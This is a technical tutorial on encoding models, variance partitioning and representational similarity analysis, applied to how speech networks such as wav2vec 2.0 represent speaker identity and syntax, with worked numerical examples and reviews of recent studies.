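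Three feature sets divide the explained variance into seven parts, and *m* sets divide it into 2ᵐ − 1. Calculating all the parts requires fitting that many models. One of the brain datasets that Dupré la Tour and colleagues analysed had 22 feature sets, which would require over four million models. They propose splitting the full model's R² directly, by crediting each set according to how its portion of the prediction relates to the activations. This requires only one fitted model, but it divides the shared variance by another convention and can also give negative shares. If only the unique contributions are needed, it is enough to fit the full model and one model without each feature set.

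### Choices that change the result

Ordinary ridge regression applies one λ to all features, so the result depends on their units. If the researcher records pitch in kilohertz instead of hertz, its values shrink by a factor of 1,000. Its weight must then be 1,000 times larger to make the same predictions, which makes the penalty on that weight a million times larger. Standardising the features removes this dependence on units, and *Interpretable Embeddings of Speech Enhance and Explain Brain Encoding Performance* (2025), a study that predicts brain responses to speech, does so before fitting. But the feature sets may still need different penalties, for instance because they differ in size, sparsity or how well they predict.

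Banded ridge regression gives each feature set its own penalty. With feature sets Y₁ to Yₘ, it minimises

‖X − ΣᵢYᵢBᵢ‖² + Σᵢλᵢ‖Bᵢ‖².

This is equivalent to multiplying each set by √(μ/λᵢ), for any positive number μ, and running ordinary ridge regression with μ as the penalty. A set with a very large λᵢ shrinks almost to nothing, so cross-validation can effectively drop sets that don't help. Dupré la Tour and colleagues illustrate the benefit with brain scans of people watching films. Labels for the objects and actions in a scene predicted activity even in early visual areas, because these labels correlate with motion on the screen. When they fitted labels and motion together with banded ridge, the model effectively dropped the labels in early visual areas and the motion in areas associated with meaning.

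Researchers should interpret the weights cautiously for the same reason. If one of two overlapping sets is strictly better, banded ridge tends to use only that one. If the two are identical, the choice between them is arbitrary. A speaker set that gets almost no weight when fitted with acoustics might still predict well alone, so the researcher should also fit it alone. Banded ridge can also make the wrong choice. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) points out that a feature set can help on the validation data but harm predictions on the test data, and corrects for this in its analysis.

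Another drawback of separate penalties is that the search takes more computation. With the nine candidate penalties that Shen and colleagues used, a grid search needs nine trials for one shared λ, but 9⁵, or 59,049, for separate penalties on five feature sets. Dupré la Tour and colleagues therefore sample combinations at random or follow the gradient of the validation score. Shen and colleagues used ordinary ridge regression with a single penalty, which may matter most when they compare their many speaker columns with their 25 acoustic ones.

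The compressed word features showed that the number of columns also matters, so removing a feature set could change the score just by reducing that number. To check this, Shen and colleagues shuffled the rows of a feature set instead of deleting it, which keeps the number of columns but breaks the features' link to the activations. The results for speaker identity were nearly the same. This rules out an effect of the column count on the fit, but not the advantage of a richer feature set. Guo and colleagues controlled for size more directly by comparing their features for word meaning with random selections that had the same number of features or the same variance.

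Measuring one property poorly can inflate the contribution of another. In the worked example, the researcher might replace the 20-millisecond acoustic measures with better ones that also cover the whole recording. If acoustics alone then reached 0.49 and the full model stayed at 0.50, the speaker's unique contribution would fall from 0.04 to 0.01, even though the network and the speaker columns had not changed. The way a property is coded also affects how well it predicts activations. Shen and colleagues got better predictions when they coded each frame with the probability of every speech sound than when they kept only the most likely sound.

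Nadolskis, Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2026), in *Predictor Construction Can Reverse Multimodal Neural Contrasts*, show that such a change can reverse a conclusion. Using fMRI responses from two people who had viewed thousands of photographs, they measured how much a vision network's features improve predictions of those responses based on a text description of the same photograph. In brain areas that respond to places, the vision features added more to a single caption of about 10 words than to a spoken description of about 41 words, by 0.012 and 0.015 in correlation score for the two people. When the researchers joined four captions to match the length of the spoken description, the vision features added less to the captions than to the spoken description, by 0.031 and 0.023.

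Both comparisons used the same photographs, brain responses and visual features. Most of the difference came from how well the text alone predicted the responses. Nadolskis and colleagues don't claim that length alone caused the reversal, since four captions also come from four writers and repeat each other. They recommend looking at the separate scores behind every difference and trying other versions of the competing features. In the speech example, this would mean reporting 0.30, 0.46 and 0.50 along with the 0.04, and repeating the analysis with another set of acoustic measures.

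Nonlinear effects can mislead in a similar way. A unit that is most active for medium-pitched voices, and less active for high and low ones, may show no linear relation to pitch. The speaker columns can still predict part of its activity, because some speakers have medium-pitched voices and others don't. The researcher would then mistake an effect of pitch for an effect of speaker identity. Adding columns for different ranges of pitch would be enough to fix this, and the regression can stay linear. *Simple Acoustic Features Can Explain Phoneme-Based Predictions of Cortical Responses to Speech* describes the usual arrangement, in which the researcher first transforms the sound nonlinearly into features and then fits a linear model.

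Combinations of properties are harder to cover. If Anna's "s" differs from other people's in a way that her other sounds don't, a model that adds a speaker effect to a sound effect will miss that difference. Covering every combination of 251 speakers and 40 speech sounds would take 10,040 columns, many of which would apply to few frames. Another reason to keep the model simple is that a flexible enough regression could extract a picture's content from its pixels. Dupré la Tour and colleagues use only linear models so that a good score points to information that is explicit in the features.

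### Chance and uncertainty

A permutation test estimates the scores that would arise by chance. The researcher shuffles the model's predictions across the test frames, recalculates R² and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If none of the shuffled scores reaches the real one, the p-value is about 0.001. But because frames from the same recording resemble each other, shuffling them individually makes chance scores look less variable than they are. Kolling and Toneva had the same problem with brain scans, so they shuffled blocks of consecutive scans and recalculated the whole partition each time.

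To test the speaker's unique contribution, the researcher can shuffle the speaker labels between recordings, refit the full model each time and count how often the gain over acoustics reaches 0.04. Shuffling the full model's predictions would test the wrong hypothesis, because acoustics alone could make the result significant. Shuffling the labels also breaks the natural link between speakers and their acoustics, so a stricter version swaps labels only between recordings with similar acoustic measures.

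With enough data, almost any contribution above zero becomes significant, and Shen and colleagues had about 230,000 frames. The 0.0007 that Kolling and Toneva found was also significant, and positive in all seven listeners, but it is very small. The size of a contribution and its confidence interval are usually more informative than the p-value.

The bootstrap can provide an interval by drawing many new test sets from the original one with replacement. Nadolskis and colleagues drew 1,000 such sets of images and used the same sets for every model in a comparison. An image that is hard to predict tends to be hard for both models, so the difference between their scores varies less than either score. They didn't refit the models, so their intervals leave out uncertainty from the training data.

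For speech, whether to draw recordings or speakers depends on the claim, as it does when splitting the data. Shen and colleagues repeated their analysis with ten other random seeds to measure how much the choice of frames affected the results, and got intervals narrower than 0.002. These intervals don't account for the choice of speakers or corpus. They also come from only one trained network. A claim about every network trained the same way would require testing several, much as a claim about people requires testing several listeners.

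### Unexplained variance without noise

Brain researchers estimate how much of the variance in brain responses is noise by showing the same stimulus several times. In *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*, Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant (2025) define the explainable variance as the fraction that is consistent across repetitions. No encoding model can be expected to predict the rest. A trained network's activations normally have no such noise, so all of their variance is explainable in principle.

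The 0.50 that the two feature sets leave unexplained in the worked example is therefore mostly a real response to something in the recordings. A small part comes from estimating the weights with limited data. The rest could reflect the words, the room or the speaker's mood, none of which has a column. It could also come from properties that the existing columns measure badly, or from effects that aren't linear.

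A given coding may be unable to predict some of the variance in the activations, however much data the researcher collects. One-hot columns for speaker identity can never predict how the activations change while Anna talks, so their highest possible R² is the share of variance due to differences between the speakers' averages.

*Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) partitioned the variance of word vectors from T5, a language network, among factors such as colour and spatial relation. Together the factors explained about 75% of the variance. The rest comes from factors missing from the list or from combinations that an additive model can't express, not from measurement noise.

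## Speaker identity in wav2vec 2.0: decoding and encoding compared

Shen and colleagues applied this procedure to wav2vec 2.0, fitting decoding models and encoding models to the same activations. The speaker seems to matter much more in the decoding results than in the encoding results. In the original network's last layer, a linear classifier identifies the speaker from a single frame with 94.5% accuracy, but the speaker columns add less to the encoding model of that layer than 25 simple measurements of the sound do.

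### The networks and features

The study compares three versions of the 12-layer network. The base version has had only its original training on unlabelled recordings. The second has had further training, called tuning, to transcribe speech. Shen and colleagues tuned the third version themselves to identify the speakers in LibriSpeech's 100-hour set. They took about 230,000 frames from the same 100 hours and described each frame with five sets of features:

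| Feature set | What it codes | Columns |
|---|---|---|
| Acoustics | pitch, loudness, formants, voice quality and the shape of the sound spectrum | 25 |
| Phonetics | the probability of each speech sound, estimated by software | one per speech sound |
| Speaker | who is reading | one per speaker |
| Syntax | part of speech, grammatical role, position in the sentence and in its syntax tree | one per category, plus four numerical measures |
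| Lexicon | the word, as a fastText vector, which is the same wherever the word occurs | 100 |

For each layer, they fitted a ridge regression to all five sets, refitted it without one or two of them, and recorded the rise in unexplained variance. They also trained linear decoding models on the same layers.

### Decoding the speaker and the speech sounds

Decoding accuracy in the base version varies widely from layer to layer. The scores below are balanced accuracies, which average the accuracies for individual speakers or speech sounds so that common ones don't count more than rare ones. Layer 0 comes before the first transformer layer.

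| Layer | Speaker (%) | Speech sound (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.7 | 39.9 |
| 3 | 70.4 | 55.6 |
| 6 | 45.7 | 69.8 |
| 9 | 63.6 | 70.3 |
| 10 | 77.8 | 65.5 |
| 11 | 64.3 | 43.3 |
| 12 | 94.5 | 46.3 |

The speaker becomes easier to decode up to layer 3, harder in the middle layers, and easiest in the last layer. Speech sounds show almost the opposite pattern, with their best scores between layers 5 and 9.

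The best scores, 94.5% for speakers and 70.3% for speech sounds, are not evidence that the network represents speakers more strongly, because the tasks differ in difficulty and number of classes. The labels also differ in quality, since LibriSpeech records who read each passage, while software estimated the speech sounds and presumably made some errors.

As expected, the speaker becomes harder to decode towards the top layers of the version tuned for transcription, while speech sounds stay easy to decode. Tuning for speakers makes the speaker easier to decode and speech sounds harder. Both properties can still be decoded well above the baseline in every layer of all three networks.

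### What the speaker columns add

In every layer of both the base version and the version tuned for transcription, removing the acoustic features reduces the encoding model's performance more than removing the speaker columns does. Removing the phonetic features also has a larger effect than removing the speaker columns. Shen and colleagues publish these results as curves, so the order of the effects is clearer than their exact sizes.

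The contrast is greatest in layer 12 of the base version, where the speaker is easy to decode. As in the thin rectangle of Anna's and Ben's recordings, the difference between speakers is reliable enough for a decoder but small compared with the total variation. Most of the variation between single frames evidently comes from other things, including the sound being spoken.

The size of the feature sets can't explain why the acoustic features contributed more than the speaker features. When Shen and colleagues reduced the word vectors to fewer columns, they found that larger sets tend to contribute more, but the speaker set has about ten times as many columns as the acoustic set. They ran that check only on the word vectors, so it doesn't show how much the speaker set's contribution would shrink with fewer columns. Differences in microphones and books can't explain the low speaker score either,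 because they would tend to raise it.

A more serious possibility is that the acoustic features capture part of the speaker's identity. Shen and colleagues conclude that these local features contain almost no speaker characteristics, because a classifier given only the acoustic features reached 6.1% accuracy, or 7.1% with the phonetic features added. But accuracy at naming one person among 251 is a poor measure of the overlap. If the features revealed only whether the speaker was a man or a woman, the classifier would have to guess among roughly 125 people and be right about 0.8% of the time, yet the features could still predict the largest difference between speakers' average activations.

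There is evidence from a related network that sex and pitch do account for a large difference of this kind. Janse van Rensburg, van Niekerk and Kamper (2026), in *Interpreting Speaker Characteristics in the Dimensions of Self-Supervised Speech Features*, averaged activations over each recording in the same 100 hours of LibriSpeech and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the averages vary most. In layer 6 of WavLM-Large, a 24-layer speech network, the direction with the most variance tracked pitch and the speaker's sex. The second tracked loudness and speaking rate, and the fourth tracked the second formant. Most of these characteristics are also in the acoustic set that Shen and colleagues used, so the acoustic columns can probably predict some of the differences between speakers without the speaker columns.

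Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Timbre Hide?*, help explain why short measurements are bad at identifying individuals. They split recordings into pitch and spectral envelope, the broad shape of the spectrum produced by the vocal tract, and recombined these parts across speakers. As measured by one speaker-recognition network, recordings that kept a person's envelope retained 79.3% of the original similarity to that person's voice, compared with 26.2% for recordings that kept only the pitch. But the envelope also changes with every speech sound, so in 20 milliseconds of sound it is hard to separate the speaker's effect on the envelope from the vowel's.

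Removing two feature sets together and refitting the model can measure this overlap. Suppose removing the speaker columns raises unexplained variance by 0.02, removing acoustics raises it by 0.10, and removing both raises it by 0.17. The extra 0.05 is variance that either set could predict while the other was missing, and reporting only the 0.02 would miss it. Shen and colleagues include the joint removals in their graphs, but their main conclusion that the speaker's contribution is modest is based on the separate removals. That conclusion is therefore best read as describing how much speaker identity adds beyond these acoustic measurements.

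The claim is also about single frames. The directions that Janse van Rensburg and colleagues found describe averages over whole recordings, where the speaker accounts for a larger share of the variance.

### Comparing the three networks

Shen and colleagues found that the speaker's contribution is smaller in the network tuned for transcription than in the base version. In the upper layers, phonetic features contribute more and acoustic features less. We would expect this if tuning for transcription emphasised which sounds people make over how their voices sound.

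These comparisons avoid the problem of unequal feature sets, but each contribution is a share of the layer's total variance, which tuning can change. Suppose differences between speakers account for 10 units of variance out of 100. If tuning doubles the other 90 units, the speaker's share falls from 10% to about 5%, although the differences are as large as before. A smaller share therefore doesn't prove that tuning removed information about the speaker. A researcher could distinguish the two cases by also reporting the variance in its original units.

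The ordering reverses in the network tuned to identify speakers. From about layer 7 upwards, removing acoustic or phonetic features barely changes the variance explained, but removing the speaker columns leaves nearly all of it unexplained, even though the other four feature sets remain. The full encoding model predicts most of the variance in layers 9 to 12 and nearly all of it in the final layers.

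There is little doubt about how to divide the explained variance here, because the features other than the speaker columns predict almost nothing and so can share almost nothing with them. The upper layers also seem to separate the speakers in a way that no longer closely follows acoustic measures such as pitch. If they placed people with high voices on one side and people with low voices on the other, the pitch column should have predicted part of the difference.

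Speech sounds can still be decoded from the same layers with what Shen and colleagues call non-trivial accuracy. So the description of these layers as almost exclusively dedicated to the speaker is right about the variance, but not about all the information they contain. The result also doesn't show what the network does with either kind of information. Removing the speaker columns changes the regression but not the network, and Shen and colleagues state that their method is observational and can't establish causes.

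### How general the reversal is

This striking reversal comes from a favourable test. Shen and colleagues tuned the network on LibriSpeech's 100-hour set and took all the frames for their analysis from the same set. They held out 20% of their data from the regression, but the network had probably already been trained to identify the speakers in those recordings.

A network trained to identify 251 people can succeed by giving all of Anna's frames nearly the same activations. It could do this especially well for recordings it was trained on, partly by memorising them. A new recording of Anna might produce more scattered activations, and the speaker columns would then explain less. Testing the tuned network on new recordings of the same people would show how much of the effect remains.

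Shen and colleagues also tested a public version of wav2vec 2.0 tuned for speaker identification and were surprised that it closely resembled the base version. They suggest two possible reasons. The public version was tuned on VoxCeleb, whose celebrity interviews differ from audiobooks, and it may have been tuned with a different procedure.

The second reason may be enough to explain the result. *Wav2Vec2-Base for Speaker Identification*, the model's description on the AI model-sharing site Hugging Face, links it to SUPERB, a benchmark for speech networks. According to *SUPERB* (2021), the benchmark trains small prediction modules on top of a shared network that stays frozen. If the public model was made this way, its transformer layers are the same as the base version's, so no reversal was possible and the model can't be used to test whether the reversal generalises.

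Stuhlmann and Saxer (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Transformer Layers in Wav2Vec 2.0, XLS-R, and Whisper*, provide a more informative comparison. They tuned a 24-layer version of wav2vec 2.0 to identify 110 people, then examined its layers with 2,500 recordings of 50 people who were apparently not among the 110. For each layer, they measured the highest correlation possible between a weighted sum of the activations and a weighted sum of the speaker columns. This correlation peaked at layer 7 and was lowest in the last layer, even though that layer was closest to the tuned output.

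They also clustered the recordings by their activations, without using the speaker labels. The last layer had the tightest clusters, but the clusters in later layers matched the actual speakers less well. This may be because the upper layers group a new voice with the most similar voices from the tuning data. The study is small, and it differs from Shen and colleagues' study in network size, languages and measures, so it doesn't directly contradict their results. But it gives a reason to doubt that a network's top layers would separate new speakers as cleanly as the ones it was tuned on.

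### Syntax and word identity

The second experiment tests whether networks represent grammar or only the words that tend to go with it. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a decoder could identify it by recognising the word. The fastText word vectors alone predicted the part of speech with 62.8% accuracy.

Shen and colleagues fitted encoding models to the base and transcription versions of wav2vec 2.0 and to BERT, a text network. In all three, removing the word vectors reduced prediction accuracy more than removing the syntactic features. Removing only the syntactic features still reduced accuracy, which is evidence against the idea that words alone explain the activations. Word vectors and syntactic features both contributed more in BERT than in the speech networks. Tuning wav2vec 2.0 for transcription increased both contributions, although the full model predicted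 the tuned network's activations somewhat less well.

The evidence for grammar has a weakness similar to that of the evidence for speaker identity. The fastText vector for "run" is the same in "a long run" and "they run", so the part of speech can add information about the word's meaning in that sentence. The syntactic set also includes the word's position and the sentence's length. BERT receives each token's position as input, so some of the syntactic contribution could come from position alone. Removing position and length separately would show how much of the contribution is left for grammar.

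### Where other studies find the speaker

Other researchers disagree about which layers of wav2vec 2.0 make the speaker easiest to decode. In *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations* (2025), Chiu, Fung and colleagues tested 11 speech networks on recordings of 1,327 speakers. They averaged the activations over each recording and trained a classifier with one hidden layer of 500 units to identify the speaker from these averages. The speaker was easiest to identify at layer 3 of the 12-layer wav2vec 2.0, with 84.3% accuracy on the validation recordings, and at layer 19 of the 24-layer version, with 96.0%.

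They also tested five speaker-related attributes: sex, pitch, speaking rate, loudness and emotion. In the 12-layer wav2vec 2.0, pitch was easiest to classify at layer 1, sex at layer 3 and speaking rate at layer 8. The early peak for speaker identity is therefore close to those for pitch and sex. An encoding model would measure how much speaker identity helps predict the network's activations beyond these attributes, which decoding scores can't show.

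Zhou and colleagues found an even earlier peak with 20 Mandarin speakers. A classifier trained on averaged activations scored 99.3% at layer 1 of wav2vec 2.0 and 95.0% at layer 12. In *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*, Huo and Dunbar (2025) trained their own 12-layer wav2vec 2.0 and found that speaker identity instead correlated most strongly with its final layers.

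| Study | Recordings | Activations | Method | Best layers for the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | LibriSpeech | single frames | linear classifier | 12 |
| Huo and Dunbar | LibriSpeech | averages | canonical correlation | final layers |
| Chiu and colleagues | mixed English corpora | averages | classifier with a hidden layer | 3 |
| Zhou and colleagues | AISHELL-1, Mandarin | averages | small classifier | 1 |

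Averaging alone can't explain the disagreement, because Huo and Dunbar also averaged over recordings and still found the strongest correlation at the top of the network. The late peak also doesn't require recordings from the network's training data, since they tested on a part of LibriSpeech outside its 960 training hours.

Chiu and colleagues describe training the classifier for one pass through 212,400 recordings in batches of 1,024, or about 207 updates of its weights. After so few updates, a layer's score partly reflects how quickly the classifier can learn from it, and longer training might favour a different layer. But the same training was enough for a classifier to reach about 98% on vectors from specialised speaker-recognition networks, so it works well when the speakers are clearly separated.

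Their training and validation sets contain different recordings but can share speakers, as in the study by Shen and colleagues. The separate test set has only 200 recordings, so the 12-layer network's score of 84.5% is uncertain by about five percentage points either way. The validation score is more precise because it is based on 23,603 recordings.

The late peak may also come from the corpus, since both studies that found one used LibriSpeech. Besides having different voices, its speakers read different books in different recording conditions, and these other differences might be especially easy to decode from the last layer. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for librispeech_asr* lists a chapter number for every recording, so a researcher could train on some of a reader's chapters and test on others. If accuracy then fell much more in layer 12 than in layer 3, the late peak would be partly due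 to the chapter or the recording session. If it didn't, the next step would be to run the same classifier, trained to the same point, on all of these corpora.

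## Running a representational similarity analysis

Basic RSA has no classifier or regression to train, so its result can't depend on how long one was trained. The researcher still has to choose how to measure distance, which distances the property predicts and how to compare the two. *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues, 2025) describes current practice in neuroscience, provides software for it (rsatoolbox), and divides the work into four steps. For a speech network, the researcher obtains one vector of activations per recording, computes the distance between every pair of vectors, compares these distances with the predicted ones, and estimates how uncertain the result is.

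### Building the two tables

N recordings make N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 recordings make 45 pairs and 100 make 4,950. The dissimilarity matrix (RDM) holds each pair twice, once on each side of its diagonal. The diagonal holds each recording's distance from itself, which is always zero. The researcher therefore uses only the entries on one side of the diagonal.

The model RDM has the same layout but holds the distances that the property predicts. For speaker identity, the entry is 0 for two recordings of the same person and 1 for two recordings of different people. These entries carry the same information as one-hot columns. For a measured property such as pitch, the entry can be the absolute difference between the two recordings' values.

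The second RDM can also come from a brain. *On the similarities of representations in artificial and brain neural networks* (Wingfield, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared the layers of a speech recogniser with the brain responses of people listening to the same 400 words. The early layers corresponded to early responses in the primary auditory cortex, and the later layers to later responses in the surrounding regions. One woman spoke all 400 words, so differences between voices couldn't affect the result.

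The thin rectangle of Anna's and Ben's recordings shows what the comparison can miss. Suppose a layer has only two units, and the activations for the two people reading sentences 1 and 2 are A1 = (0, 0), A2 = (0, 3), B1 = (1, 0) and B2 = (1, 3). The first unit is 0 for Anna and 1 for Ben, so a decoder can identify the speaker without error. The four recordings make six pairs:

| Pair | Distance | Squared distance | Speaker RDM | Sentence RDM |
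|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| B1, B2 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| A1, B1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A2, B2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A1, B2 | 3.16 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| A2, B1 | 3.16 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

The sentence RDM's Pearson correlation with the distances is 0.998, and its Spearman correlation, which uses ranks instead of values, is 0.87. The speaker RDM's correlations with the distances are −0.44 (Pearson) and 0 (Spearman). Someone who saw only the speaker RDM's correlations would probably conclude that the layer doesn't represent the speaker.

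The negative correlation is a side effect of the design. Because no recording is paired with itself, two recordings by the same person always contain different sentences. The speaker and sentence RDMs therefore correlate at −0.5. If the first unit were switched off, the layer would separate only the sentences, and the speaker RDM would correlate with the layer's distances at exactly −0.5. The observed −0.44 is slightly higher because the layer does separate the speakers a little. The effect shrinks in larger designs. With 10 people each reading the same 10 sentences, the two RDMs correlate at only −0.1.

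### Fitting both properties together

A joint regression recovers both properties from the squared distances. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between two points is the sum of their squared differences along each axis. In every row of the table,

squared distance = 9 × sentence + 1 × speaker.

Regressing the squared distances on both RDMs therefore gives weights of 9 and 1, the squared separations of the sentences and the speakers. Both RDMs need to be in the regression, because the speaker RDM by itself still correlates with the squared distances at −0.41.

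A perfect fit is not evidence here, though, because the six pairs have only three different distances, and a regression with two weights and an intercept can match any three values. The regression fits the squared distances without an intercept. It also fits the unsquared distances perfectly, but with weights of 2.16 and 0.16 and an intercept of 0.84, none of which is a separation between the points.

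In a real layer, the direction that separates the speakers may not be perpendicular to the one that separates the sentences. In this design, that would make one diagonal of the rectangle longer and the other shorter. The regression would no longer fit every pair, but the changes in the two squared diagonals cancel out, so the weights would still be correct.

Both common software packages support this kind of analysis. *MNE-RSA* (2020) offers linear regression and partial correlation for comparing several RDMs at once. In rsatoolbox, researchers can fit a weighted sum of RDMs and require the weights to be positive, since giving a property more weight can't make inputs that differ in it more similar.

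The researcher has to test the fitted weights on new data, as in any regression, and has to split the recordings rather than the pairs. Suppose there are 20 recordings, which make 190 pairs. If the researcher uses 10 recordings for fitting and 10 for testing, each half has 45 pairs. The other 100 pairs combine a recording from each half, so the researcher can't use them for either purpose.

### Choosing a distance

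Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance used in the example, suits questions about how the activations are arranged at their original scale. Squared Euclidean distance is better for regression because it adds up across properties. Both depend on the length of the vectors, so if loudness makes all activations larger, a loud recording will lie far from a quiet one by the same person.

Cosine distance ignores length and compares only directions:

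1 − (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Here x · y is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries, and ‖x‖ is the length of x. Cosine distance suits speaker-recognition networks, because developers usually train and use them to compare recordings by this angle. In other networks, the result depends heavily on where the origin is. In the example, A1 is at the origin and has no direction, so its cosine distance from the other points is undefined. Subtracting the average of the four points, (0.5, 1.5), gives all four vectors the same length. The cosine distances are then the squared Euclidean distances divided by 5, so the two measures lead to the same conclusion. Researchers who use cosine distance should therefore report whether they centred the activations.

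Correlation distance is 1 − r, where r is the correlation between two vectors across the units. It equals cosine distance after subtracting each vector's own mean. Wingfield and colleagues used it for both the network and the brain. Van den Bosch and colleagues explain that brain researchers have reason to remove the mean because each voxel averages the activity of many neurons, which gives overall activation too much weight in the measured pattern. This reason doesn't apply to a network whose units the researcher can read directly, and removing the mean can hide a real difference between inputs. They also warn that scaling the vectors can exaggerate differences. Two inputs that produce only weak noise have a correlation near 0, and so a correlation distance of about 1, although no decoder could tell them apart.

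Noise makes points look farther apart than they are, and cross-validated distances correct for this. A trained network normally has no measurement noise, so distances between single recordings don't need the correction. It becomes useful when each row of the RDM stands for a speaker whose position is estimated by averaging a few recordings. If each speaker has n recordings, with a total variance of V around that speaker's true average, the squared distance between two speakers' averages is too large by about 2V/n. With V = 20, the excess is 10 for four recordings and 0.4 for a hundred. In a corpus with unequal numbers of recordings, the speakers with the fewest recordings will look the most distinctive.

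To remove this bias, the researcher splits each speaker's recordings into two halves and computes the difference between Anna's and Ben's averages in each half:

d = (a₁ − b₁) · (a₂ − b₂)

The errors in the two halves are independent, so their products average to zero. If Anna and Ben really had the same average, d would sometimes be positive and sometimes negative. van den Bosch and colleagues advise keeping the negative values, because replacing them with zeros would bring back the bias. The halves should come from different sessions, because a microphone's effect won't cancel out if it is present in both.

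Another option is Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to the noise. For speaker averages, the noise is the variation between recordings by the same person. A small difference between Anna and Ben then counts as large if it lies along a direction in which neither varies much. In the four-recording example, neither speaker varies at all along the first axis, so they would count as perfectly separated. The cross-validated form, which van den Bosch and colleagues call crossnobis, is closely related to a linear decoder. It is therefore suitable for testing whether the speakers can be told apart, but not for measuring how much of the layer's overall arrangement is due to the speaker.

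### Choosing a comparison

Pearson correlation measures whether the observed distances increase linearly with the predicted ones. It suits a model RDM that makes numerical predictions, for example that a 40-hertz difference in pitch produces twice the distance of a 20-hertz difference. The speaker RDM predicts only that recordings by the same person are closer together than recordings by different people. Van den Bosch and colleagues recommend a rank correlation for predictions about order alone.

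They don't recommend the usual Spearman correlation, because it favours models that predict many ties. They prefer a variant called ρₐ, the average Spearman correlation over all the ways of breaking the ties at random. For the sentence RDM in the example, ρₐ is 0.69 instead of 0.87. A ρₐ of 0.69 is the highest possible for a model RDM with two zeros and four ones, and the sentence RDM reaches it because both same-sentence distances are shorter than all the others. The difference matters when a researcher compares a speaker RDM, which has only two values, with a pitch RDM that predicts a full ranking, because Spearman correlation would give the speaker RDM an advantage for being less specific.

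Whitened comparisons, another group of measures, correct for the relationships between distances in an RDM. They compare models more accurately when the distances are noisy. Under simple assumptions about noise, one of them is equivalent to linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), a popular measure for comparing the layers of two networks.

### Testing significance

The 4,950 pairs made from 100 recordings are not independent observations, because each recording is in 99 pairs. If a cough in one recording changes its activations, 99 distances change at once. A standard test that treated the pairs as independent would assign a p-value of about 0.0004 to a correlation of 0.05, which greatly overstates the evidence.

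The solution is to shuffle the recordings instead of the pairs. The researcher randomly reassigns the speaker labels to the recordings, rebuilds the model RDM and recomputes the correlation. This is equivalent to reordering the rows and columns of one RDM together, as in a Mantel test. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026), a comparison of image captions with brain responses, used 1,000 such shuffles.

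The four recordings can be divided into two groups of two in only three ways: by speaker, by sentence, or with A1 and B2 in one group and A2 and B1 in the other. The division by sentence has the highest correlation of the three, so its p-value is 1/3, and the correlation of 0.998 is not significant. If the researcher shuffled the six pairs instead, there would be 15 ways to place the two zeros in the model RDM, and the p-value would be 1/15, or about 0.07. But most of those arrangements are impossible. In one of them, for example, A1 has the same speaker as both A2 and B1, but A2 and B1 have different speakers.

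More recordings make a significant result possible. With three recordings from each of two speakers, the six recordings can be split into two equal groups in 10 ways, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.1. With four recordings each, there are 35 ways, and the lowest possible p-value is about 0.03.

The hypothesis determines which labels to shuffle. To test for an effect of the speaker when sentences also matter, the researcher can shuffle speaker labels only among recordings of the same sentence, which leaves the sentence effect unchanged. To test whether a layer separates men from women, the researcher has to shuffle the sex labels across speakers, giving all of a person's recordings the same label. Otherwise, any difference between individuals could look like an effect of sex.

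To get a confidence interval, the researcher can use the bootstrap again, drawing recordings rather than pairs. Some recordings will be drawn more than once, and the distance between a recording and its copy is zero in both RDMs, which would inflate the agreement between them. Schütt and colleagues (2023) exclude these entries in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*. They confirm with simulations that the remaining entries give a good estimate of how much the result would vary with new inputs. To make a claim about speakers in general, the researcher should draw speakers instead of recordings.

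Comparisons with people require resampling the people as well as the inputs, because different listeners could also change the result. Schütt and colleagues show that resampling both together counts the noise three times. Suppose the true variance of the result is 7, with 4 from the inputs, 2 from the people and 1 from noise. Resampling only the inputs gives about 5, only the people about 3, and both about 9. Their correction doubles the sum of the first two estimates and subtracts the third, which gives 2 × (5 + 3) − 9 = 7. Without the correction, the test is too conservative and can miss real differences between models.

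### Comparing speech networks with listeners

In *Human-like cross-language generalisation in deep neural speaker embeddings and its acoustic foundations*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) used RSA to test whether the similarities between voices in speaker-recognition networks match those people perceive. They used recordings of 10 women who spoke both Cantonese and English, with two short phrases in each language. They analysed 220 of the 780 possible pairs: 55 in Cantonese, 55 in English and 110 with one recording in each language. In 40 of the pairs, both recordings were of the same woman. Forty listeners had rated every pair on a nine-point scale. Half spoke both languages, and half spoke English but no Cantonese.

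Xu and colleagues ran the recordings through 18 networks and computed the cosine distance between the resulting speaker vectors. They then trained each network further on about nine hours of Cantonese speech and repeated the analysis. The Spearman correlations between the networks' distances and the listeners' ratings ranged from 0.34 to 0.57 and averaged 0.44. The extra training made no significant difference. For Cantonese pairs, the networks' distances matched the ratings of bilingual listeners slightly better (by 0.053) than the ratings of listeners who knew only English.

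Matching a voice across languages was harder for both the networks and the listeners. The average cosine similarity was higher for the same woman than for different women by 0.19 when both recordings were in Cantonese, 0.21 when both were in English, and 0.16 when the languages differed. Listeners rated pairs in different languages as less similar, particularly when the speaker was the same.

The significance tests appear to treat the networks as the sample and check whether the correlations are consistently above zero across them. But all of the networks processed the same 10 voices, and many had been trained on the same corpora. Adding more networks wouldn't show that the result holds for other speakers. The bootstrap over speakers would address this, although its intervals would probably be wide with only 10 women.

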